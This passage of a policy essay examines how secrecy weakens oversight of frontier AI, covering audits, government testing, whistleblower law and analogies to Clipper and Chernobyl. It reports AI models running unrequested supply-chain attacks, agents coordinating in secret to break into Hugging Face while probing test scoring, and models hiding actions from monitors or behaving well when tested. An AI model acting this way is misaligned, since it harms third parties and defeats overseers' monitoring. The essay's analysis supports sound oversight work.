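The first commenter also worried that some of Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers might misuse the models. The reply cited monitoring and the small number of users. The discussion then narrowed to models without the usual refusals, where abuse is hard to identify because a dangerous request may be part of legitimate research. A follow-up suggestion was to limit how much each researcher could use the model and have people audit about 0.1% of the transcripts. The misuse problem therefore looks manageable, although nobody in the exchange had tried this at scale.

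Some recent game theory makes the race harder to dismiss. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, models two firms that make a permanent disaster more likely as they develop a technology, and works out when both would stop. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, describes the paper in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. If the firms trust each other very little, they race until the disaster happens. With intermediate trust, they might stop immediately or race to disaster. More transparency can at first make an immediate stop harder to sustain, because each firm would rather wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped than risk stopping first. Transparency helps again only when each firm can learn quickly enough that the other has stopped.

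This suggests that partial openness, which Kokotajlo proposed in 2025, could sometimes make a race worse. But the model is about whether firms can see each other stop. A developer could publish evidence that its AI system deceives people without revealing how it trained the system or how fast it is moving. So the result supports caution about disclosing progress more than it supports hiding safety findings.

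One LessWrong commenter objected that whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent system will have all the power, whether or not the public is watching, because nobody has a reliable way to combine the preferences of all humanity. If so, openness would not disperse power as Kokotajlo hopes. It could still help people notice an abuse before the system became that powerful.

A reader on the AI Futures Project site thought it might now be rational for a lab to hide its system from the government and risk getting caught, because an administration that knew about the system could threaten the lab for access to it. The government's June 2026 directive against Anthropic gives some support to this worry. But if a lab hid its work from officials too, even fewer people could check it, so the objection changes who is in the secret group more than it changes Kokotajlo's conclusion.

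### Inspections and alarms

Kokotajlo mostly wants more outsiders to be able to notice a problem, rather than more official inspections. Political scientists have long distinguished these two approaches, which *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls "fire alarms" and "police patrols". With fire alarms, Congress makes rules that help citizens and interest groups watch government agencies and complain when something goes wrong. With police patrols, Congress looks for problems in the agencies itself, whether or not anyone has complained.

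According to Magazinnik's MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, patrols involve reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings, all of which is costly. Alarms work only if outsiders can get information, challenge decisions in court and organise. Legislators tend to prefer alarms because interest groups then bear the cost of monitoring, and legislators can take credit for fixing problems voters care about. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress controls the agencies better than its lack of patrolling suggests.

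That optimistic conclusion depends on outsiders knowing what an agency does. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, point out that few outsiders could raise an alarm about intelligence agencies. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told them that intelligence is "a black box", without the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of the government. He contrasted it with Walter Reed, a military hospital where *Washington Post* reporters exposed problems.

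Outsiders can still learn of a problem in a secret agency, but usually someone has to leak it. Grossman and Simon give the example of the NSA's programme for monitoring international calls and emails without warrants. Congress's own classification rules kept Congress from building public pressure by the usual means. Public and congressional scrutiny followed after *The New York Times* revealed the programme.

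Secrecy weakens patrols less, because intelligence committees can still hold closed hearings and shame officials in private. But according to Grossman and Simon, these committees lack Congress's strongest tool, the power to grant or withhold money. Separate appropriations committees write the agencies' budgets, mostly without seeing the classified information that the intelligence committees rely on. Without tips, inspectors have to guess where to look. Mike DeWine, a former senator, said that intelligence officials do answer questions, "but you have to ask the right questions". Inspectors also lose free analysis from outside groups. Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence agencies, told Farrell, a fellow political scientist, that in other policy areas all sorts of interest groups analyse what agencies are doing, because the information is unclassified and online.

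Secrecy isn't the only reason routine congressional oversight of intelligence is weak. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart puts much of the blame on Congress's own limited expertise in intelligence and weak control over the budget. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress that began in 2009 had ever worked in an intelligence agency, and voters rarely reward members for learning the subject. Classification makes this worse, since the makers of spy satellites can't lobby as openly as the makers of fighter jets. But declassifying everything would not make legislators experts in intelligence, and the same is probably true of frontier AI.

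The government privately reviews unreleased models, but it selects them only for their hacking ability. An outside researcher or an employee could report any problem they found, including one that officials had never thought to test for. Preventing these reports would therefore do the most harm where the danger is unfamiliar, as it often is with a new AI model.

### When safeguards fail together

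Engineers have a name for one event that disables several safeguards they expected to fail independently: a common-cause failure.

Imagine a factory with two backup pumps, each of which fails 1% of the times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together only once in 10,000 times. But if both run on the same power supply, which is down once in 1,000 times, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. A third pump on the same supply would hardly help, though one with its own generator would.

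The checks on frontier AI all depend on access to information. Suppose officials classify a test showing that a model deceives its operators. Independent testers can't get the details they need to repeat it, and journals can't publish it. An employee who describes it to a reporter risks prosecution, and most members of Congress don't know to ask about it. The officials may have a good reason unrelated to oversight, but their one decision weakens all of these checks.

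Another oversight channel helps only if it has its own access to the facts. If ten research institutes all rely on a developer's published reports, they could all lose their source of information at once if those reports stop.

The engineering comparison understates the problem with secrecy, because a power cut is an accident, while the people the channels are supposed to check can often choose what to keep secret. They have the strongest reason to hide information when it would embarrass or incriminate them.

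One LessWrong commenter suggested that a misaligned AI might also prefer secrecy, and might persuade the people in charge not to bring in others who could catch it. This is speculative, since it would require a system that knew it was misaligned and could influence its operators. If it happened, the AI would be helping to disable the checks on itself.

### A hypothetical calculation

To see how much a common cause can matter, suppose outside testing has a 0.4 chance of catching a particular dangerous fact, published findings and whistleblowing each have a 0.3 chance, and public institutions have a 0.2 chance. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

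A channel's chance of missing the fact is 1 minus its chance of catching it. If the four channels work independently, the chance that they all miss the fact is their individual chances of missing it multiplied together.

| Hypothetical case | Chance that everyone misses the fact |
|---|---|
| No secrecy | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.235, or 24% |
| Secrecy cuts only outside testing, from 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.353, or 35% |
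| Secrecy cuts all four channels to a quarter | 0.9 × 0.925 × 0.925 × 0.95 = 0.732, or 73% |
| The same, with a cleared overseer who catches half of what remains | 0.732 × 0.5 = 0.366, or 37% |

None of the four channels is very reliable, but without secrecy, together they reveal the fact about three times in four. Damaging only the best channel does limited harm, because the other three still work. When secrecy damages all four, no intact channel is left to compensate, and the fact usually stays hidden.

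In this example, a cleared overseer, such as an inspector general, helps a great deal by catching half of what the other checks miss. But that is a lot to expect of one office, and the fact still stays hidden more often than the 24% of the time it would without secrecy. To get back to 24%, the overseer would have to catch about 68% of what the other checks miss. An overseer who catches half would also help without secrecy, cutting the 24% to 12%.

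### What the independence assumption hides

Even the 73% figure assumes that the channels fail independently once secrecy is in place, which isn't how a common cause works. Suppose instead that officials completely hide three out of every four dangerous facts and leave the rest alone. Each channel still catches a quarter as many as before. But all four miss every hidden fact, plus 24% of the others, so together they miss 81%. Better testers or braver employees couldn't bring that below 75%, because the hidden facts would never reach them. (This treats whistleblowers as unable to get a hidden fact out at all, which is harsher than reality.)

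Shared blind spots reduce the loss that secrecy causes. Some facts would be hard for anyone to find, such as deception by a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Suppose that half of all dangerous facts are undetectable, and that each channel catches the other half twice as often as in the first example. Each channel's average catch rate stays the same, but 51% of the facts now get past all four channels even without secrecy. If secrecy cuts every channel's catch rate to a quarter of its original level, this rises to 76%. The increase is 25 percentage points, compared with about 50 in the first example.

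So the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. Secrecy weakens oversight in all these versions, but how much depends on how often the channels would have found the problem without secrecy.

The simple calculation also ignores how one channel's findings can help another. An outside tester might notice that a model's reports don't always match what it did, without being able to prove that it was deceiving anyone. If the tester published this, an employee might recognise the pattern in the company's own logs and report it, and a congressional committee might then demand an audit that settled the question. The calculation would count the tester's incomplete finding as a miss, even though it started the inquiry. Secrecy that suppressed this first clue would also make the later channels less likely to discover the problem, so the total loss would be larger than the sum of the damage to each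 channel separately.

Secrecy rarely affects every channel equally, though. Anyone with access to a released model can test it, even if the government's own results are secret. Developers can still publish their own findings, and California requires the largest ones to publish some of them. If secrecy cut the other three channels' chances of catching the fact to a quarter but left published findings at 0.3, everyone would miss it 55% of the time, rather than the 73% when all four are cut. Protecting one channel could therefore help a lot, provided that its information doesn't come from the channels that secrecy has weakened.

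Company secrecy is the biggest difficulty for a claim about national security, because it could produce much the same effect without the state. Kokotajlo's argument begins with company leaders, who have their own reasons to hide what they have built. Developers already control who tests their unreleased models, and they can use contracts to keep employees quiet. In the example, if company secrecy alone had already halved each channel's chances, everyone would miss the fact 52% of the time before any official got involved. If national-security secrecy then halved the chances again, the figure would reach the same 73%, but the government would have added only about 21 percentage points.

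Government secrecy should therefore be compared with what companies would disclose without it, which is far from everything. But company secrecy is easier to undo. A legislature can order a developer to publish its findings, and a court can make it hand over documents. Once the government also wants the information kept secret, anyone seeking its release has to overcome the government's objections as well as the company's.

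## Can outsiders still test the models and learn what the tests found?

Anyone can test a frontier model once it is on sale, and many researchers do. Far fewer outsiders can test an unreleased model, remove a model's safeguards or read the records of how a developer uses its models internally. How much the public learns of their findings depends partly on the country. The US government's testing centre has stopped publishing its assessments of models, while its British counterpart still publishes some.

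### What an outside audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders can't learn whether to trust a developer by reading only what it publishes, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes audits in which independent experts check a developer's claims using private information and then publish conclusions that other people can rely on, much as accountants do with company finances.

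An auditor needs access to the model. For a basic check, it may be enough to send requests and read the answers. But the filters that block dangerous requests also hide what the model could do without them, so estimating the worst case requires a version with the filters off. Deception is harder to find because a deceptive model can behave well during tests. To detect it, auditors may need to examine the calculations inside the model or retrain it to see what changes.

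Auditors also need internal documents, such as training logs, incident reports and records of who approved a release. Suppose a developer's public model passes every test, but the developer's engineers use another version that is allowed to change the company's code. An auditor who saw only the public model could judge it correctly but would not have assessed the internal version. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". Even a thorough audit can go out of date within days if the developer loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool.

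It is difficult for an auditor to be independent of a company that pays it and can replace it. Brundage and colleagues recommend limits on how much an audit firm earns from one client, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and eventually payment from someone other than the company. Current practice is far from this. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promote the work of outside evaluators, but their companies can limit the evaluators' access and go without their evaluations.

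Finally, auditors need to be free to report what they find. Most now work under private contracts, and developers can influence what they examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Brundage and colleagues accept that the public may get only a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full one. If nobody outside the company may read an audit, outsiders can't use it to decide whether to trust the model, though the developer can still use it to fix the model.

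### Which audits secrecy allows

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. The last column below shows how the classification rules apply to their description of each level.

| Level | What auditors get | What they can catch | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks with the model and some documents | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out | Uncleared auditors can do it, unless the model or the test is classified |
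| 2, moderate | Months of access, with logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Carelessness, and favourable results picked from a larger set | Uncleared auditors can do it if the developer is free to share its records |
| 3, high | Years of access to every model, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Uncleared auditors can't do it in full if some of the work is classified |
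| 4, very high | Constant monitoring and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception by a company with ample resources | Probably requires government help, and perhaps clearances |

Secrecy therefore rules out particular auditors and public reports more than whole levels of audit. Brundage and colleagues even expect a level 4 audit to need access to national-security information. A cleared team could in principle do a better audit than an uncleared one, though the public might never see its conclusions.

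However, requiring clearances could conflict with level 4, at which several independently chosen teams are supposed to check the company without depending on any common source. If every team needs a clearance from the same government, they all depend on that government, and it could deny clearance to an auditor whose findings it disliked. This would matter most if officials were themselves misusing the AI system.

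Compartmentalisation can also defeat the purpose of a level 3 audit. Dividing the work among auditors is a normal way to protect commercial secrets, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it in some cases, but they also want a lead auditor to combine the results. If nobody may see both the model's test transcripts and the list of systems the model can change, each auditor could correctly find nothing alarming in their own part while the company was taking a serious risk.

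Auditors would normally treat a company's unexplained refusal to share information as a bad sign. But if the company says the information is classified, an auditor without a security clearance can't assess that reason.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was already achievable, for perhaps $300,000 to $600,000 per audit, and expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible with existing technology. At levels 1 and 2, auditors still have to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Nobody had built a working system of deep audits, so national-security secrecy hasn't taken one away.

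### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use their models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition while its release was still months away.

A misaligned model could do damage during this period. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on models that do "privileged tasks", such as writing training code, producing training data or testing other models. A misaligned model doing these tasks could distort safety research, put hidden flaws into software or corrupt the data used to train its successor. A check shortly before release, like the government's voluntary review, could come too late to prevent this.

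California already requires the largest developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and New York's law has a similar confidential requirement. But Charnock and colleagues found that the rules don't spell out what developers should disclose. They suggest about 15 questions on what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards are in place and who is in charge. They would start with four:

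- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The answer to the last question would show whether a model had many chances to alter its successor without anyone noticing. A developer would answer the questions whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days.

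Charnock and colleagues propose a general public report and a fuller private one for regulators or trusted evaluators. They would keep some information private because a detailed description of the monitoring could help a hacker, or the model itself, get around it, and news that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might push rivals to do the same.

The obvious weakness is that the developer writes both reports. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify the reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could be used against them later. This seems optimistic, since the record can be used against a developer only if the truth comes out. Charnock and colleagues also note that pressure to publish might discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely.

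Outsiders have checked AI companies' internal systems a few times. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. The companies evidently thought they could give outsiders access without losing their secrets, but they did so voluntarily and could withdraw that access.

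### What the American testers published

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had better access to models than most private auditors. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and staff from other agencies could take part in the evaluations.

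The announcement concerned new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow testing in classified environments. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes these agreements as building on earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Classified testing makes sense if, for example, testers want to compare a model's answers with real weapons information. Nothing public shows how many of the 40 evaluations were classified.

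A week after the announcement, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that it had disappeared, and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why. In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The testing continued. The Journal's account relies on unnamed sources, but the Associated Press also found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August.

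The evaluations that CAISI is known to have published since it was renamed in 2025 are mainly of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers security weaknesses and censorship in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST also published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, and *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* followed in spring 2026. The evaluations include American models such as GPT-5 for comparison. The centre published more about American models under its earlier name. In late 2024, it and the British institute published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, based on tests done before the models were released.

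Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download the weights of these Chinese models, so CAISI could test them without promising a company confidentiality. But as a result, Americans have recently been able to read their government's findings about foreign models more easily than those about the models most Americans use.

The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows why publication is useful. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared this with an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. Readers could see the disagreement and ask which tests each side had used, which they can't do when CAISI doesn't publish a result.

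Unpublished tests can still make a model safer. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave American and British government testers non-public versions of the filters that protect their models. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. It is sensible to keep an unfixed weakness private for a while, but a rival with a similar weakness may not hear about it, and customers can't tell whether the developer fixed everything.

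CAISI still helps others test models, but it has stopped publishing its own reports on how particular models performed. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, a data company, released in October with the centre, by then renamed CAISSI. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered a question even when they recognised that someone could misuse the answer. In November, NIST used *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to ask for comments on draft guidance about evaluation methods.

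Security may not have been the main reason for stopping. The *Journal* reported that some officials saw the June instruction as an attempt by the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and his allies to gain more say over testing. A White House spokeswoman said that Cairncross was doing excellent work and that the administration was working closely together. CAISI was also easy to sideline because it has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

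In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Homeland Security Newswire), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. If officials withhold the criteria and results, people can't tell whether an approved model was safe or whether the testers were competent.

### The British institute's findings

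Britain's AI Security Institute works on many of the same dangers as CAISI and publishes some of its findings about American models. In April 2026 it reported on the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result didn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

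The institute's September report on GPT-6 Astra bears more directly on misalignment. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute tested a pre-release version in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches targets by tampering with software they rely on. The targets were outside its assignment, and nobody had asked for the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

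A customer can't infer from these percentages how often the released version would misbehave, because that version has its filters on and does different work. The comparison between the models is more informative. The newer one carried out unrequested attacks more than four times as often, a difference that a benchmark of hacking skill alone, like the American one, could miss.

A government body with "security" in its name can test a company's model before release and still tell the public that the model did something dangerous. The institute published the rate and a description of the behaviour, which are useful to an overseer but of little use to an attacker. This is strong evidence that findings about hacking don't always have to stay secret.

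The British institute's published findings are weaker evidence about what an intelligence agency would publish, because the institute is part of Britain's science and technology department, whereas the American order gave the central role to the NSA. British officials may also be holding back more serious findings, and outsiders can't tell what share of the results they have seen. The Astra findings came out about three and a half weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. That was too late to inform a public debate about whether to release it, though still useful as a warning to users.

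### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let METR investigate what led them to do it. METR published the results in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

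METR also looked at why the agents carried out the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Hiding the answers more carefully might therefore not have prevented the attack.

Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its servers, but it would have needed OpenAI's records to learn how the agents had coordinated. A researcher could not have discovered this by questioning the public version of a model either. METR could report its findings because it had access to internal material and permission to publish, which is roughly what Brundage and colleagues recommend.

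The case is a limited model for oversight. METR investigated after the harm was done, and OpenAI chose to give it access. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. METR's conclusion about the attack's purpose depends on interpreting what the agents wrote, which may not fully reflect what caused their behaviour. A short study of one incident also can't show how often similar coordination happens unnoticed.

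If the agents had instead been taking a test under a government contract, an official might have been able to classify the records. METR would then have needed cleared staff to investigate and the government's permission to publish its findings.

### The secret cipher and the flaw around it

Cleared experts have reviewed a secret technology for the public before. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls but still let police listen in if they had legal authority. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and classified it. Cryptographers objected that they couldn't trust a cipher they weren't allowed to study. In response, the government invited five outside experts to examine it in secret and report their conclusions publicly.

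The five were Ernest Brickell, Dorothy Denning, Stephen Kent, David Maher and Walter Tuchman. Their *SKIPJACK Review* of July 1993 found no significant risk that anyone could break the cipher by a shortcut. They also expected that it would be 36 years before trying every possible key cost as little as it then did for the government's existing standard cipher. They had little time, so they relied on the NSA's evaluations as well as their own tests.

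The reviewers added that Skipjack's strength didn't depend on keeping its design secret. The government kept it secret because someone could use a public design to build compatible devices that left out the police access. The reviewers postponed assessing the wider system until a later report, which they seem never to have published.

The flaw was in that wider system. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). He had been testing an early encryption card that used the same scheme as Clipper. To let police recover the key, each device sent a 128-bit block of data with the encrypted message. The receiving device checked the block using a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from other data, and refused to decrypt the message if the check failed.

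A 16-bit number has only 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible values. A random block would therefore pass the check about once in 65,536 attempts. Each attempt took Blaze's card about 38 milliseconds, so finding a false block took about 42 minutes on average:

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

A user could then send the false block with a message. The encryption would work normally, but the police could not recover the key. The delay made this impractical for setting up an ordinary phone call, as Blaze acknowledged, but not for email or stored files.

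Blaze did not need to see Skipjack, which the NSA kept classified until 1998. Soon after its release, outside cryptographers found a theoretical attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling, but not on the complete cipher. The cleared reviewers had apparently been right about the part they examined.

The comparison with AI holds for the scope of a secret review, because cleared experts can do honest, competent work on the question they are given and still miss a related problem outside it. The government's classified benchmark for AI measures hacking skill, so it could miss a model's deception, much as the review of Skipjack missed the weak checksum. Blaze's work also shows that an outsider may need only the ability to test a system and publish the result, while the most sensitive details stay secret.

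But Blaze had the card itself, and outside researchers have no such access to a model that a company uses only internally. His result was also unusually easy to confirm, since anyone could do the arithmetic and repeat the search. A claim that a model deceives people in some fraction of runs is harder to confirm, because the fraction depends on the model's instructions and tools and on how the researcher judges each answer. An AI model might also behave better when it is being tested, unlike an encryption card.

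### The warning from Ignalina

The Soviet RBMK nuclear reactor shows what can happen when testers find a danger and the people running the system don't get a usable warning. Operators slow a reactor by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In the RBMK, most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move down, its graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel before the absorbing part arrived. An emergency shutdown could therefore increase power in the lower part of the reactor for a few seconds.

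Physicists observed this in 1983 during tests of a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's nuclear agency, described what followed in its report *INSAG-7* (1992). The reactor's designers informed the other plants and said they would change the design, but the changes weren't made. The plants' operating instructions didn't include the recommended precautions either. The belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur seems to have been widespread.

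On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were running a test at low power with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. Their rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the reactor, but later estimates put the number at about eight. The operators thought this rule was mainly there to help them control how power was distributed. Nobody had made clear to them that breaking it could turn the shutdown system into a hazard. Within seconds of their pressing the emergency button, the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The RBMK reactor's tendency to gain power as its cooling water boiled also contributed to the accident.

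Secrecy was only part of the reason the warning failed. The designers did give the plants some information, and complacency explains much of what happened next. But Soviet secrecy about reactor problems made complacency easier. Operators had learned little about a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant that exposed related weaknesses. Independent scientists couldn't publicly ask why the designers hadn't fixed the rods.

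The same thing could happen with a classified finding about an AI model. If testers discovered that a model starts deceiving users after working unsupervised for more than a day, officials might keep the finding secret and tell customers only to restart the model every 24 hours. A customer who thought this was routine maintenance would probably skip it when busy, just as the Chernobyl operators broke a rule whose purpose they hadn't been told.

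The comparison is weaker in other ways. The Soviet state controlled the designers, the plants, the regulator and the press, whereas AI companies compete and outsiders can test the models they sell. The rods' effect was physical, so it appeared in every reactor of the same design, while a fault in one company's model may not exist in another's. AI models are also usually easier to repair. Soviet engineers had to modify the rods at every plant, but a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can change it for all its customers at once, provided the testers are allowed to tell the developer what they found.

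## Can an employee who sees danger still report it?

Employees often learn of a problem before any outside tester could, because they work with model versions that a company never sells. Almost all of them can lawfully report it to someone. But classification limits whom they may tell and keeps most retaliation disputes out of court. It can also turn talking to a reporter from a breach of contract into a crime.

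Suppose an engineer discovers, while fixing an unrelated fault, that an internal model has been leaving some of its actions out of the summaries it writes for the software that monitors it. She finds this by comparing the summaries with the model's logs. Most of the omitted actions broke the model's instructions, and nobody was testing it for deception. She tells her manager, who thanks her but does nothing. The table shows her position under US law in early November 2026, depending on where she works.

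| | Ordinary employee in California | Cleared employee of an intelligence contractor | Member of a special access programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom she may tell | Managers, the state attorney general, a federal authority | Cleared managers, inspectors general, agency heads, the congressional intelligence committees | Only those officials and legislators who have access to the programme |
| What protects her | SB 53 and California's general labour law | A federal ban on reprisals by intelligence agencies and their contractors | The federal ban on reprisals |
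| Who decides a retaliation claim | A court | Inspectors general investigate, and the agency head has the last word | The agency head, with few people able to see the evidence |
| If she tells the press | She may lose her job and face a lawsuit | She may go to prison | She may go to prison |

### An ordinary employee in California

California's SB 53 gives "covered employees" two ways to report a danger. One lets them report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court could read that definition to include anyone who works on information security, or only the safety team. An engineer who accidentally came across logs showing such a danger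 might not qualify.

Any employee may report what she reasonably believes to be a violation of the law, including SB 53. Her finding didn't come from a test designed to bring out deception, so it could be one of the safety incidents that developers must report to the state. She could report the company if it missed the 15-day deadline for reporting it, or if it had published a materially false statement about how it manages such risks.

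Under California's law, a covered employee may report danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids developers to use contracts to stop these reports. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to the company's directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that a director accused in a report is not shown it.

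If the company punished her, she could sue. Once she showed that her report had contributed to the punishment, the company would have to prove that it would have punished her anyway. This matters because motives are hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

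The law doesn't protect contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is very little for a company with over $500 million in revenue, though damages from a lawsuit could be much larger. The officials who receive a report may also be unable to do much with it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

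SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If a model is dangerous mainly because of what a federal agency is lawfully doing with it, an employee might lose the right to report the danger as a catastrophic risk, even if nothing is classified.

SB 53 also does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. The company could dismiss her and sue for breach of confidentiality. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who report a suspected violation in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but not to people who tell the press.

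### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced, would fill several of these gaps. It would cover independent contractors and former staff, and protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, managers and any member of Congress. Companies could not remove these protections by contract. An employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a jury in federal court. If she won, she would get her job back and twice her lost pay.

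Under the bill, an employee could report any security lapse that might let a person or foreign government steal a state-of-the-art system. She could also report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A model hiding its actions from its monitors could well qualify as such a danger, and she would not have to show that 50 people might die.

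But the bill protects only a "lawful act", and it has no clause on classified information. If the finding were classified, giving it to a member of Congress through the wrong channel might be unlawful and so unprotected. The bill would help most in the many cases where a company or an official cites security but nobody has classified anything.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that the bill also might not protect evaluators hired to test models, or employees who report violations of state AI law. Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

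Congress could instead leave the California engineer worse off. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House package that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. A Senate proposal would also stop states from enforcing some of their AI laws, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If California's disclosure rules no longer applied, employees could no longer report breaches of them as violations. The effect on employees would depend largely on whether Congress passed whistleblower protection at the same time.

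### A contractor with a clearance

Now suppose the company is building the model for the NSA, the engineer has a clearance, and the logs are classified. She can no longer take them to California's attorney general, because a state law can't authorise anyone to receive federal secrets.

The employee's protection depends on which agency is the customer. Employees of most federal contractors who report wrongdoing can take a retaliation claim to the agency's inspector general and eventually to a federal court. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of section* excludes intelligence work from the government's 2013 contracting rules. The rules don't apply to a disclosure by an intelligence contractor's employee if it relates to an intelligence agency's activity or if she discovered the information while working on the contract, and her finding meets both conditions.

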